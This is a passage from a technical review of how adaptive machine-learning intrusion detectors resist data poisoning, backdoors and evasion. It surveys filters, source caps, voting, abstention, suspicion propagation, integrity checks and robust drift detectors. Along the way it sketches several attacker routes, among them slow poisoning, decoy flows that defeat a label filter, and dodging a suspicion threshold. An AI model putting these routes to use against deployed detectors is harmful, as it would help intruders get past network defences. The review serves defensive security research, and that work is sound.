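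*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) uses the models closest to those in a live detector. It tests five online learners, including a Hoeffding tree and Adaptive Random Forest, on streaming traffic from smart devices, against attackers who can't see inside the model and have limited budgets. In Nwokoye and colleagues' noise tests, some of these learners apparently gave every flow the same label. A detector that labels every flow an attack can't be evaded, so testers should check its false alarms before concluding that it resists evasion.

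To find out what updating contributes, engineers can start several copies of a detector from one snapshot and change one condition at a time:

| Copy of the detector | Attacker's knowledge | What happens to evasive records | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | From the first day | Never enter training | Baseline |
| Updates | From the first day | Never enter training | How fast knowledge goes stale |
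| Updates | Current | Never enter training | Whether the updated model is easier or harder to evade |
| Updates | Current | Enter with correct labels, after a realistic delay | How much the detector learns from attacks that analysts find |
| Updates | Current | Enter as benign if the detector accepts them | Whether evasion turns into poisoning |

elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment corresponds to the second run. The Android study and Herzog and colleagues' first series correspond to the third, and their second series to the fourth, except that those detectors retrained monthly or yearly on malware. Rivas and Piplai's defender could use pseudo-labels, but they don't report what those did separately, so none of these studies isolates the last run. For a detector that labels its own traffic, that is the most important one.

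The second run should use attacker knowledge of several ages, such as an hour, a day and a week. If a real attacker would need two days to prepare, the relevant figure is the success rate with two-day-old knowledge, even if the rate is low after a week. In every run, testers should send the altered traffic through a test network, let the detector's own software compute the features, and check that all 40 megabytes arrive intact, because an evasion that corrupts the file isn't a successful theft.

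## Controlling which traffic may train the model

Keeping a bad record out of training is usually easier than removing its influence afterwards. An operator can check a record when the detector classifies it, while it waits in storage, and just before a model update. Every check delays or discards some legitimate traffic, so the detector adapts more slowly.

### Training only on traffic that raised no alarm

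The simplest filter keeps any record that raised an alarm out of training. Viegas, Santin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecção de Intrusão Através de Aprendizagem de Fluxo no Ambiente do Adversário*, showed the risk of omitting it by testing MCOD, an anomaly detector that keeps the last 10,000 packets in a window and accepts a new packet if at least 50 of them lie close to it. MCOD adds every packet to the window, even those it flags as anomalous. About 50 near-identical attack packets, or half a percent of the window, are therefore enough to make the next one look normal.

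On a test network, three machines flooded a server with useless packets while 100 clients used it normally. MCOD flagged 0.81% of the packets in a SYN flood (a flood of connection requests) and 0.81% of the normal packets, so it was no more likely to flag an attack packet than a normal one. It flagged an even smaller share of the packets in two floods that used other protocols.

Viegas and colleagues propose a design in which flagged packets never enter the window of normal traffic, however often similar packets arrive, so an attacker can't make an attack look normal by repeating it. This filter doesn't stop slow poisoning, because a slow poisoner's packets are never flagged. Kloft and Laskov's attacker shifted the centroid of a detector that already had this filter.

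The filter also blocks legitimate changes. If a company moves its mail to the cloud over a weekend, the new connections raise alarms and are kept out of training until someone approves them. Without that approval, the detector can adapt only to gradual changes, which can include slow poisoning.

New legitimate traffic and poison can both look unfamiliar. Traffic from a new backup program may be as far from earlier traffic as a planted flow is. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues ran the drift detector CADE on Android apps in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024). They found backdoored apps and merely new ones scattered over the same regions, where a distance threshold could not reliably separate them. Telling poison from new legitimate traffic takes evidence from outside the traffic record, such as who sent the traffic or what was discovered about it later.

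### Holding records back

An operator can store new records for a fixed period before training on them. As with monthly retraining, this leaves time to correct a wrong label, for example when a vendor publishes a signature that matches the theft of 40 megabytes.

How much it helps to hold records back before training depends on how quickly intrusions are discovered. If half of the undiscovered intrusions are found every 10 days, a 30-day hold leaves 12.5% undiscovered and a 90-day hold leaves about 0.2%. If finding half takes 200 days, the same holds leave 90% and 73%. Holding records back therefore works well against worms and other conspicuous attacks, but poorly against patient intruders. It does even less against harmless flows that an attacker sends only to shift the model, because they never cause an incident that could be discovered.

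The main drawback of holding traffic before training on it is lag. If a nightly backup grows by 5% a month, a detector with a 30-day hold always checks backups about 5% larger than any it has learned from. Storage is less of a problem, since ten million flows a day at 500 bytes each add up to 450 gigabytes in 90 days.

Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin (2026), in *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested the effect of delayed training on traffic from a link between Japan and the United States. The dataset, MAWIFlow, covers 15 minutes of each day in 2014 and contains 81 million records. Their system sets aside flows it can't classify with confidence and trains on them after 30, 60 or 90 days. The share of such flows rose only from 0.38% to 0.47% and 0.56% as the delay grew, and they report little effect on accuracy. A three-month delay therefore did little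 harm on that link, though traffic combined from many users may change less abruptly than traffic on a single company's network. The experiment had no attacker, so it did not measure how much protection the delay would give.

### Limiting each source's share

An attacker who supplies a share ν of the training data can move a centroid detector by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii on average. An operator can choose the largest movement to tolerate and solve for ν to find how much of the training data any one source may contribute.

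In Kloft and Laskov's tests, the exploit nearest to normal traffic lay 0.058 radii outside the boundary, so suppose the operator tolerates a displacement of 0.05. Solving ν/(1 − ν) = 0.05 gives

ν = 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8%.

To also withstand an attacker with ten sources, the operator can let each source supply at most 0.48% of the training data, or about 48 of the last 10,000 records. This cap applies to the records in the model's memory, not to the day's traffic. The operator also needs some extra margin to allow for chance fluctuations around the average.

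With this cap, an attacker needs the following numbers of sources:

| Attack | Displacement needed (radii) | Share of training data | Sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit nearest to normal traffic | 0.058 | 5.5% | 12 |
| Exploit farthest from normal traffic | 0.179 | 15.2% | 32 |
| Theft of 40 megabytes in one upload | 1.25 | 55.6% | 117 |

An attacker will find it hard to take control of 117 laptops inside a company if every device must authenticate before it connects, but he can easily reach a public web server from 117 addresses. He can rent a botnet, use the billions of addresses that may come with a single ordinary IPv6 connection, or, with some protocols, forge the sender's address. Counting each network block as one source makes this harder, but it also puts thousands of innocent customers under one cap.

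The cap also distorts the training data. A backup server that produces a fifth of all flows can supply only 0.48% of the data the model learns from, so its traffic may start to raise alarms. The operator can exempt a few such machines, but they then become the best targets for an attacker. With a cap of 0.48% per source, at least 210 sources must be active to fill the memory, so a company with fewer needs a looser cap.

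All this applies to detectors that an attacker can shift only with a large volume of traffic. But Spelter and colleagues' backdoor reached full success by poisoning 0.005% of the training data, about a hundredth of what this cap allows a single source.

### Cleaning data by vote

Many attacks occur in only part of the training period. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, built a cleaning method on this observation:

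1. Divide the training period into slices of about three hours and train a small model on each.
2. Let all the small models judge every packet that is a candidate for training.
3. Remove a packet if more than a share V of the models find it abnormal.
4. Train the final detector on the remaining packets.

A model from a slice that contains the attack will accept the attack, but the models from the other slices outvote it.

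The test used 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, including attacks on forum software. The first 300 hours produced 100 small models, the next 100 hours supplied the data to be cleaned, and the last 100 were for testing. Both detectors, Anagram and Payl, look for unusual byte patterns in packets.

| Detector | Server | Attack packets detected: uncleaned | Cleaned | False positives: uncleaned | Cleaned |
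|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram | www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram | lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl | www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl | lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

The improvement is large, but the perfect scores are probably too high, because each test set had fewer than 100 attack packets from a handful of exploits, and Cretu and colleagues chose the value of V that gave the best detection.

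The method fails when an attack is present in most slices. With one of the attack packets in every slice and in the data to be cleaned, Anagram detected only 29% to 38% of the attacks. When V = 0.35, a packet stays in training if at least 65 of the 100 models accept it, so an attacker has to be present in 65 slices, or about eight days of traffic, but doesn't need to send much in each.

New legitimate traffic has to pass the same vote. Traffic from a new program that runs around the clock would stay out of training for about eight days. A program that people use only in office hours appears in three of the eight slices in a day, so its traffic might never get enough votes. Day-long slices would solve this, but the same training period would then produce far fewer models.

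Cretu and colleagues suggest that organisations catch long-lasting attacks by exchanging models of the traffic they removed from their training data. If one site has learned as normal something that another rejected, the first site inspects or removes it. They assume that only an attacker with great resources, possibly including many source addresses, could poison all the sites at once. Because of botnets, that assumption is weaker for automated attacks than for hand-made ones.

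Another drawback is that operators may have to manually supply recent, cleaned training data and an estimate of the share of outliers. Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues describe this problem in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* and set out to automate the calibration.

### Rejecting records that make the model worse

Operators can also judge records by how they affect the model's accuracy on a trusted test set. Viegas and colleagues describe an early example, a 2008 study of a spam filter by Blaine Nelson and others. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could raise the filter's error rate by up to 36%. The defence checked whether accuracy improved when a new message was added to the training set. Viegas and colleagues object that live traffic lacks the labels this check needs. A stored test set with analyst-confirmed labels would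 partly answer the objection, but someone would have to keep it current.

A single flow rarely changes any verdict on such a set, so an operator has to test flows in groups, such as all new flows from one source. If a group is harmless, each verdict it changes should be about as likely to improve as to get worse. Six changes for the worse and none for the better would then happen by chance only once in 64 cases, so that result is a reasonable ground for setting the group aside.

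Checking how each group of traffic changes accuracy on a test set can't detect a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary flows unchanged. The check also doesn't measure effects on traffic missing from the test set. If the operator admits only groups that improve accuracy, the model will never train on traffic from a new video-call program. If the operator rejects only groups that reduce accuracy, the model will train on that traffic, but also on poison that affects only new kinds of traffic.

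### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier that must classify every flow will classify unfamiliar traffic poorly. The design by Viegas and colleagues avoids this with two anomaly detectors, one trained on normal packets and one on attacks. The system classifies a packet only if exactly one detector recognises it. Otherwise it rejects the packet, which means leaving the decision to a signature-based detector or a person.

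When the system had learned only one type of flood, it rejected every packet of the other two types. A conventional nearest-neighbour classifier trained on SYN floods missed nearly all of an ICMP flood, which uses another protocol. The system also rejected 0.04% to 0.98% of normal packets. At 0.98%, that is about 262,000 packets in the half-hour test, so another automatic system has to examine them.

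Abstaining also helped against poisoned training data. Once attack packets labelled as normal made up 3% of the training set, the nearest-neighbour classifier caught only half of the SYN flood. In the abstaining system, the same packets made the two detectors disagree, and the system rejected the attacks. These results are encouraging, but floods are among the easiest attacks to recognise, and a quiet data theft would be a harder test.

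The 2026 system by Horchulhack and colleagues uses rejected flows to update the model. Three stream learners (a Hoeffding tree, an Adaptive Random Forest and another tree ensemble) each accept their own verdict only above a set confidence. If at least two of them don't, the system stores the flow for 30 days, obtains a label and trains on it. All the models in this table began with traffic from January:

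| Set-up | Attacks detected | Benign flows classified correctly | Flows rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch models, never updated | 59.2% | 97.7% | none |
| Batch models, retrained monthly | 81.8% | 96.7% | none |
| Stream learners, never updated | 86.4% | 96.0% | none |
| Stream learners, retrained monthly | 94.2% | 95.3% | none |
| Abstaining system, never updated | 84.7% | 95.2% | 1.09% |
| Abstaining system, updated on rejected flows | 93.9% | 91.8% | 0.62% |

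Horchulhack and colleagues report the 93.9% and 91.8% in the last row as increases, but they must be the new rates, because the rates without updates were already 84.7% and 95.2%.

The advantage of abstaining is that the system detected almost as many attacks as the stream learners retrained on everything, with labels for less than 1% of the traffic. Abstaining did not make the remaining verdicts more accurate. The system's false-alarm rate was 8.2% instead of 4.7%, which means 350,000 more false alarms a day on a network with ten million benign flows a day. Its area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a model ranks attacks above benign flows, fell from 0.97 to 0.93 with the updates, while that of the ordinary stream learners rose from 0.93 to 0.98. A likely reason is that a model trained only on difficult flows gets worse at judging ordinary ones. The labels came from an automatic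 method, so an "attack" here is whatever that method considered anomalous.

Unlike a system trained on pseudo-labels, this one doesn't learn from its own confident mistakes, because it trains only on rejected flows. If it confidently passes the theft as benign, the theft stays out of training.

Abstaining gives an attacker two other openings. The first is that the 2026 system suppresses the alarm for a rejected flow. An attacker therefore only needs to make the classifiers uncertain to steal data without raising an alarm, and the flow isn't labelled until a month later. Unless another detector checks rejected flows immediately, testers should count rejected attacks as missed.

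The attacker can also influence training by sending flows that are hard to classify. On a network with ten million flows a day, a rejection rate of 0.62% produces 62,000 training records. If the attacker adds 3,000 flows that the model rejects, they make up 0.03% of the traffic but 4.6% of the training data. Correct labels limit the damage but don't rule it out, because clean-label poisoning works with correctly labelled data.

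The one-class model in the 2022 system by Horchulhack and colleagues has a related weakness, because it learns from every flow it has sent for labelling, whatever label the analyst assigns. An attacker could first send harmless flows that resemble a later attack. Analysts would correctly label them benign, but after enough of them the attack would resemble the model's training data too closely to be sent for review.

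### Carrying suspicion from one event to the next

On a host, a detector can use the history behind an event as well as the event itself. *METANOIA*, by Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), works on a provenance graph, in which the nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is an event between two of them, such as a process reading a file. Every node has a suspicion value between 0 and 1. Network connections start at 1, because the system assumes that attacks come from outside, and processes and files start at 0. When information passes from one node to another, the receiving node's value becomes

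0.95 × max(sender's value, receiver's value).

Suppose the theft in the accounts department began with a malicious download. The browser receives data from the network and gets a value of 0.95. The file it writes gets 0.90, and the process that runs the file gets 0.86.

METANOIA reads the log in 15-minute windows. A neural network predicts the type of each event, and processes involved in badly predicted events count as anomalous. If an anomalous process has a suspicion value above 0.5, the system investigates it further and may raise an alarm. Otherwise, the system adds the process to a pool that it replays to the model in later windows as examples of new but harmless behaviour. A suspicious process stays out of the pool even if the investigation ends without an alarm.

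Ying and colleagues tested the system on six datasets from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which attackers broke into monitored computers. The figures are averages over windows:

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental learning alone | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| METANOIA without suspicion values | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Full METANOIA | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| KAIROS, an earlier detector | 0.33 | 0.66 |

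In five of the six datasets, no process involved in an attack entered the replay pool. In the sixth, 12 of the 1,504 processes in the pool belonged to the attack. The log for that dataset didn't record which process started which, so suspicion could not spread along those links.

These results show that suspicion values reduce false alarms and keep the pool clean, but they are weaker evidence that suspicion values protect against poisoning. The version without suspicion values still found every attack, so there is no sign that it had learned to accept attacks. The attacks also took up less than 2% of the recorded time, which left little to learn from. Ying and colleagues report good results from a test that included attack data in training, but give no figures.

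Suspicion values protect only the replay pool. The model still trains on every event in the window, including those of suspicious processes. An attack that starts from a USB stick or with a dishonest employee begins with a value of 0. Suspicion also shrinks by 5% at each step from one process to another, so after 14 steps it falls below the threshold (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). By the printed rule, a suspicious process's value also drops by 5% each time it reads a clean file. A malicious program could therefore get below the threshold by reading about a dozen harmless files, as long as it received nothing from the network in the meantime. Ying and colleagues did not test this. A rule that never lowered a process's value when it read something clean would close the gap, but it would also make ordinary programs look more suspicious.

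Suspicion also slows adaptation for the programs that change most. Browsers and mail programs constantly receive data from the network, so they rarely qualify for the pool. METANOIA uses a separate filter to suppress some of the resulting false alarms.

### Screening retraining data for backdoors

Yudin and colleagues look for backdoors by adding noise to samples. A poisoned model accepts malicious samples that carry the attacker's pattern, so damaging the pattern should change the classification. Their test replaces some of a sample's most important features with values from other samples and measures how much the model's average "malicious" score changes.

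For network traffic, they used a neural network that reads packets as small images. They poisoned 5% of its benign training samples with a pattern of 100 bytes, and attacks with the pattern then succeeded 77% to 86% of the time. To imitate drift, they left one application out of training. With Gmail left out and 100 features replaced, the scores changed by these amounts:

| Samples | Average change in score |
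|---|---|
| Malicious, with backdoor pattern | about 225% |
| New legitimate traffic (Gmail) | about 150% |
| Familiar traffic | 25% to 75% |

This is better than general methods achieve. DUBIOUS, an earlier backdoor test, was wrong on 72% of samples when Gmail traffic was new to the model. But the best threshold for the newer test lay between 140% and 160%, close to the average for Gmail, so at this noise level the test could discard much of the new traffic that the model most needs to learn. When the researchers left out the malware family Tinba instead of Gmail, the new samples looked like familiar ones and only the backdoored samples stood out. On Android malware, noise strongly affected both new and backdoored samples, but it affected the backdoored ones more.

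The test also requires a model that already contains the backdoor. A clean model doesn't respond to the attacker's pattern, so running the test on it can't reveal the first poisoned batch. An operator could instead train a separate copy on the new batch and run the test on that copy. Even then, the test is better at finding attacks that use the pattern than at finding the harmless flows that planted it, because a harmless flow may still look benign without the pattern.

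Each noise level used 100 altered copies of each network traffic sample and 10,000 of each Android sample. At 100 copies per flow, screening ten million flows a day would require a billion extra classifications per noise level. Screening only the 62,000 flows that an abstaining system rejects would require 6.2 million.

### Protecting stored records and labels

None of these checks helps if an intruder can change a record after it passes, as in Ariffin and colleagues' replay-buffer attacks. The first defence is access control. Sensors may add records but not change them, the learner may only read them, and analysts change labels through a tool that logs who changed what.

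Integrity checks detect changes that get past these rules. When a sensor stores a flow, it computes a message authentication code, a short value that depends on the record and a secret key. The labelling tool does the same for each label. Before an update, the learner's software recomputes the codes and rejects any record whose code doesn't match. Codes for single records don't reveal deletions, and an intruder who deletes every stored example of a worm could make the model forget it, so the system also needs an authenticated list of everything the buffer should contain.

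Provenance here means a stored history of where each record and label came from. It lets analysts find and withdraw everything that came from a compromised laptop or a faulty labelling tool once they have identified the source, but it doesn't prevent poisoning.

| Attack | Effect of these protections |
|---|---|
| Changing labels or features in the replay buffer | Integrity checks detect it before the next update |
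| Replacing a snapshot | Integrity checks detect it if they also cover snapshots |
| Sending poisoned traffic | None at first, because the records are authentic; provenance helps to remove them later |
| Assigning wrong labels from a stolen analyst account | The labels pass the checks, but the log shows which ones to withdraw |
| Taking over a sensor or stealing its key | The intruder can produce valid codes for false records |

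METANOIA depends on a protected log, since Ying and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter it. An intruder who could delete one event might break the chain of events that leads METANOIA to treat his process as suspicious.

Computing a code takes far less than a second, so it barely delays adaptation. Analysts can also relabel a random sample of the buffer, which is slower but useful. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 59 records will include at least one of them with 95% probability. The same probability requires 299 records if 1% are wrong, and about 60,000 at 0.005%, the dose at which Spelter and colleagues' backdoor reached full success. Labeling 60,000 records would take two months for five analysts who together label 1,000 flows a day. Relabeling also can't expose planted flows that are harmless, because the analysts will confirm their labels.

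## Making the learner and its drift detector more robust

Some bad records will get past any filter, so researchers have also tried to limit how much these records can affect the learner.

### Learning a new attack from ten doubtful labels

When a new worm appears, analysts may have only ten labelled flows to train the detector on, so one wrong label corrupts a tenth of the examples. Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026), in *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, built the detector NAFN for this situation. Its encoder, a neural network, turns the first 20 packets of a flow into an embedding of 320 numbers, so that similar flows lie close together. A simple classifier then labels the flow from its embedding, using either the class of the nearest stored example or logistic regression, which draws straight boundaries between classes.

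To learn the worm from ten flows, NAFN takes these steps:

1. It averages the ten embeddings. The average is the worm's prototype.
2. It keeps the five flows most similar to the prototype, averages those, and repeats this a few times, so that the prototype moves towards the core of the group.
3. It scores each of the ten flows by its similarity to the worm's prototype minus its similarity to the nearest other prototype.
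4. It keeps the five flows with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
5. It estimates the mean and spread of the remaining five, blends in the statistics of similar known classes, and draws five artificial embeddings to bring the number back to ten.

Suppose a flow has a similarity of 0.9 to the worm's prototype and 0.6 to the nearest other prototype. Its score is the difference, 0.3, so NAFN probably keeps it. A port scan that an analyst has mislabelled as the worm might have similarities of 0.5 and 0.9. Its score is −0.4, so NAFN deletes it.

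The last step, adding artificial examples, matters only for logistic regression. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with half of the labels wrong, it raised this classifier's F1 on new attacks from 32.7% to 82.7%, while the nearest-example classifier stayed at 87.0%. Two standard ways of generating examples worked equally well, so NAFN's blend seems unimportant.

Zhao and colleagues treated the three rarest attacks in each of three datasets as new and gave 10% to 50% of their examples wrong labels. The largest reported gain, 52 percentage points, comes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 at 50%. The nearest-example classifier's F1 on the new attacks was 35.3% when it learned from the wrong labels without a filter, and 87.0% with NAFN's filter. The other datasets, Edge-IIoT (industrial devices) and IoT-NID (a smart home), show a larger remaining loss:

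| Dataset | Classifier | F1 on new attacks: correct labels, no filter | Half the labels wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Nearest example | 93.4% | 87.0% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Logistic regression | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| Edge-IIoT | Nearest example | 82.2% | 65.9% |
| Edge-IIoT | Logistic regression | 82.2% | 56.2% |
| IoT-NID | Nearest example | 86.1% | 60.5% |
| IoT-NID | Logistic regression | 86.2% | 64.4% |

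The wrong labels only swapped the new attacks with each other. A detector that mistakes a worm for a password attack still raises an alarm, so much of the 52-point gain comes from naming attacks correctly. A further test, with new attacks from a different network, measured how well the detector separates attacks from benign traffic at false-positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, the nearest-example classifier scored 90.0% with correct labels, 81.4% with half of them wrong, and 89.6% once the filter was added. This 8.2-point gain is smaller, but it matters more to an operator. No test included attacks mislabelled as benign.

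Random label swaps are also easier to filter than deliberately chosen ones. If half of the labels are wrong, about five of the ten flows labelled as the worm are the worm, and the rest are split between two other attacks. The worm flows are the largest group, so the prototype moves towards them.

An attacker could instead send five nearly identical decoys from the machine that spreads the worm. A script that labels by source address would mark both the decoys and the five genuine flows as the worm. The first average lies halfway between the two groups, but the decoys are on average closer to it because the genuine flows also scatter around their own centre. NAFN may therefore keep the decoys and delete the worm's flows. If the decoys resemble no other class, the comparison with other prototypes won't remove them either. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker and leave uneven label noise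 to future work, so their results are weak evidence about labels that an attacker chooses.

When all the labels are correct, the filter still deletes half of the examples, which lowered F1 over all classes by 1 to 5 percentage points and F1 on new attacks by up to about 20 points. The best share to delete is close to the true share of wrong labels, which an operator rarely knows.

An update took only 2 to 11 minutes on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and the nearest-example classifier could process ten million flows in less than 90 seconds. But NAFN may be unable to distinguish the theft of 40 megabytes from a much smaller upload, because the first 20 packets don't show how much data will follow.

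### A drift detector that tries to ignore poison

Alongside their taxonomy of adversarial drift, Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector that learns what current traffic looks like. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses and rebuilds records much as an autoencoder does, and it monitors the reconstruction error:

R = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² ),

where the x are the record's features, the y are 1 for its labelled class and 0 for the others, and the tildes mark the network's reconstruction.

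Suppose a benign flow has two features, 0.2 and 0.9, and the label (1, 0). If the network reproduces it as 0.3, 0.8 and (0.9, 0.1), R is 0.2. If the network has not been trained on such flows and returns 0.6, 0.5 and (0.5, 0.5), R is about 0.91. Because R includes the error in the label, the detector can detect when the correct label for familiar traffic changes, as it does for the contractor's remote login after his engagement ends.

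The detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a line through the recent averages. It then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of values helps predict another. If the earlier trend no longer helps predict the next one, the detector signals drift. The rule as printed looks fragile because the error in steady traffic only fluctuates at random, so there is little trend to predict from.

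The network has to keep training to follow real drift, which exposes it to poisoned data. Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections, the first of which is a robust gradient step. If nine records in a batch each have a loss of 0.1 and a planted one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 0.59, and the planted record accounts for 85% of the total. A robust average gives less weight to large deviations, so it stays close to 0.1. The detector uses such an estimate to scale the part of the update that comes from new data. The second protection is a switch on each input feature and a model of noise. When a value appears to be noise, the switch blocks it so that the network doesn't learn from it.

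To compare drift detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk introduced a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness:

RLR = (M₀ − Mₗ) / M₀,

where M₀ is the classifier's accuracy on clean data and Mₗ its accuracy at poisoning level l. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the loss is 0.2. They average the losses over several levels, with weights that let an operator emphasise heavy attacks.

By this definition a low value is good, but the published tables treat high values as good, and the new detector reaches 0.95. Read as a loss, that would mean almost no accuracy was left. The tables probably show the share of accuracy that survived. On that reading, these are the results for the two streams of intrusion data, where WSTD is the strongest of the five existing drift detectors:

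| Drift detector | Botnet data: wrong labels | Botnet data: planted groups | KDD data: wrong labels | KDD data: planted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 73% | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| WSTD | 87% | 74% | 69% | 47% |
| Robust detector | 95% | 90% | 83% | 76% |

The robust detector ranked first on all 12 streams. It also lost less accuracy than the other detectors when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels. With labels this scarce and planted groups in the KDD data, it kept 68% of its accuracy, while WSTD kept 28%.

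The robust gradient and the switches both helped preserve accuracy. On the KDD data, averaged over fully and sparsely labelled runs, the plain network kept 61% of its accuracy under wrong labels, compared with 72% with the robust gradient alone, 66% with the switches alone and 79% with both. Under planted groups, where the switches helped more than the robust gradient, the plain network kept 26%, compared with 53% with the gradient alone, 62% with the switches alone and 72% with both.

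These results call for caution, partly because the share of accuracy that survives doesn't show how accurate the classifier was to begin with. The damage to the older detectors is also surprisingly large. A hundred planted groups in the 3.1 million KDD records are about 31,000 records apart on average, so for overall accuracy to fall by half, the classifier would have to perform badly during much of the time between groups. Korycki and Krawczyk attribute the damage to the classifier adapting to the poison, but they don't report how long it took to recover.

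The detector also has to tell planted traffic from the start of real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while an attack stays small and may come and go. Traffic from a backup program that only five employees use also stays small, so the detector may ignore it. If a patient attacker adds a few more flows each day, the attack looks like real drift. The planted groups in their experiments came from standard data generators, so nobody designed them to get past this detector.

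### Adversarial training in a detector that adapts

Adversarial training teaches a model with correctly labelled examples that an attack has altered. Nwokoye and colleagues' defence for online learners differs in that it also copied corrupted labels. Most research on adversarial training assumes that the data don't drift. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested it on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts every month. They published no comparable test on network traffic.

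AdvDA converts each program file into an image and learns from old and new files together. In this set-up it minimised

loss on old files + 0.5 × loss on new files + 0.02 × divergence.

The divergence measures how well a second network can tell old files from new ones by their embeddings. Lowering it pushes the detector towards features shared by both, so what it learns from the many old labels carries over to the new files.

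There were five updates, from July to November. Each used files from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled files from the current month, and was tested on files from the following month. Li and colleagues compared nine configurations: AdvDA without a defence, six versions trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), and two trained against an attack called MalGuise.

PGD is a feature-space attack here too. The attacker knows the whole model and slightly changes every pixel of the image. MalGuise changes the program itself by redirecting some of its internal calls through added code that does nothing, and it searches for the redirections that lower the malware score most. The attacker sees only that score, and the modified program should still work.

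A small PGD attack, of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, succeeded every time against the undefended detector. Adversarial training on the new files alone cut its success to 28.6%, and training on altered versions of both old and new files cut it to 3.2%. An attack four times as large was much harder to stop:

| Adversarial training | Large PGD attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Malware detected without an attack | Hours per update |
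|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small PGD, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Large PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The figures are averages over the five updates and false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Training against PGD left MalGuise about as successful as before, with success rates between 10.2% and 15.0% for the six versions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different changes the attacks make, since PGD alters every pixel slightly while MalGuise alters a few places in the file. An attacker can therefore use whichever method the training left out.

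A detector can have the lowest attack success rate without catching the most malware. Multiplying the share of malware detected without an attack by the share of those detections that remain under MalGuise gives a rough estimate of how much each version still catches. The estimate is 61% without a defence, 66% after training on altered new files, and only 30% after training on altered old and new files. The last version also took 77 times as long to update as the undefended detector, with most of that time spent generating altered versions of the old files.

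This estimate is probably optimistic. To compare the nine versions fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all of them could detect. This left the easiest cases, between 54 and 541 files per test. The undefended detector's resistance to MalGuise may also depend on converting files into images, because the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a detector that reads raw bytes.

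The test was stricter than most in one respect, because both attacks targeted the defended models and PGD took 20 steps in testing after only 5 in training. But the monthly labels were correct, so the experiment covers evasion but not poisoning. The benign files also had no dates and did not drift, whereas benign network traffic does.

For future work, Li and colleagues propose running a PGD-trained detector and a MalGuise-trained one side by side and raising an alarm when either detects malware. An attacker would have to evade both, but a false alarm from either would also count. If two network detectors each flagged 1% of ten million benign flows a day, together they would raise between 100,000 and 200,000 false alarms a day, depending on how often they flagged the same flows.

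### One pipeline for drift and poisoning

A live detector faces drift, wrong labels and attacks at once, which makes a combined system attractive. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues built the Hybrid Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework, which chooses between several responses. Its drift detector compares the average error in two windows of flows. With 1,000 flows per window it uses the Hoeffding bound as its threshold:

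ε = √(ln(10⁷) / 2,000) ≈ 0.09.

If the error changes by more than nine percentage points, the framework fine-tunes the model when the drift is mild and retrains it fully when the drift is severe. It also checks which features still help separate the classes and can select new ones. After a full retraining, a generative model simulates further drift to test the retrained model. An attacker who raises the error by five percentage points stays below the nine-point threshold.

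The framework's "adversarial training" against poisoning is in practice a data filter. It clusters the flows and marks outliers as suspicious. For each suspicious flow, it trains a small random forest with that flow included and rejects the flow if accuracy falls more than it normally would with a clean flow. This is the accuracy check from the early spam-filter defence, limited to suspicious records. Checking only those records saves time, but perhaps not enough. If a day's traffic contained ten million flows, clustering marked 1% of them and each check took one second, the checks would take almost 28 hours.

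Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated several kinds of drift on CICIDS2017 in batches of 2,000 to 5,000 flows. Their framework detected the drift after one to four batches. Accuracy was at least 99.8% before the drift in nearly every case, and between 94.0% and 98.2% after adaptation. Fine-tuning took 12 to 18 seconds and full retraining 74 to 77 seconds. On a network with ten million flows a day, a batch would arrive every 17 to 43 seconds, so two or more could arrive during a full retraining.

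The high starting accuracy may overstate the model's real performance. With the 32 features chosen for the framework, its F1 was 77.0% on the original data and 99.9% after Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues added synthetic examples of rare attacks. If the test data also contained synthetic examples, many of them would closely resemble training records, which could explain such a large increase.

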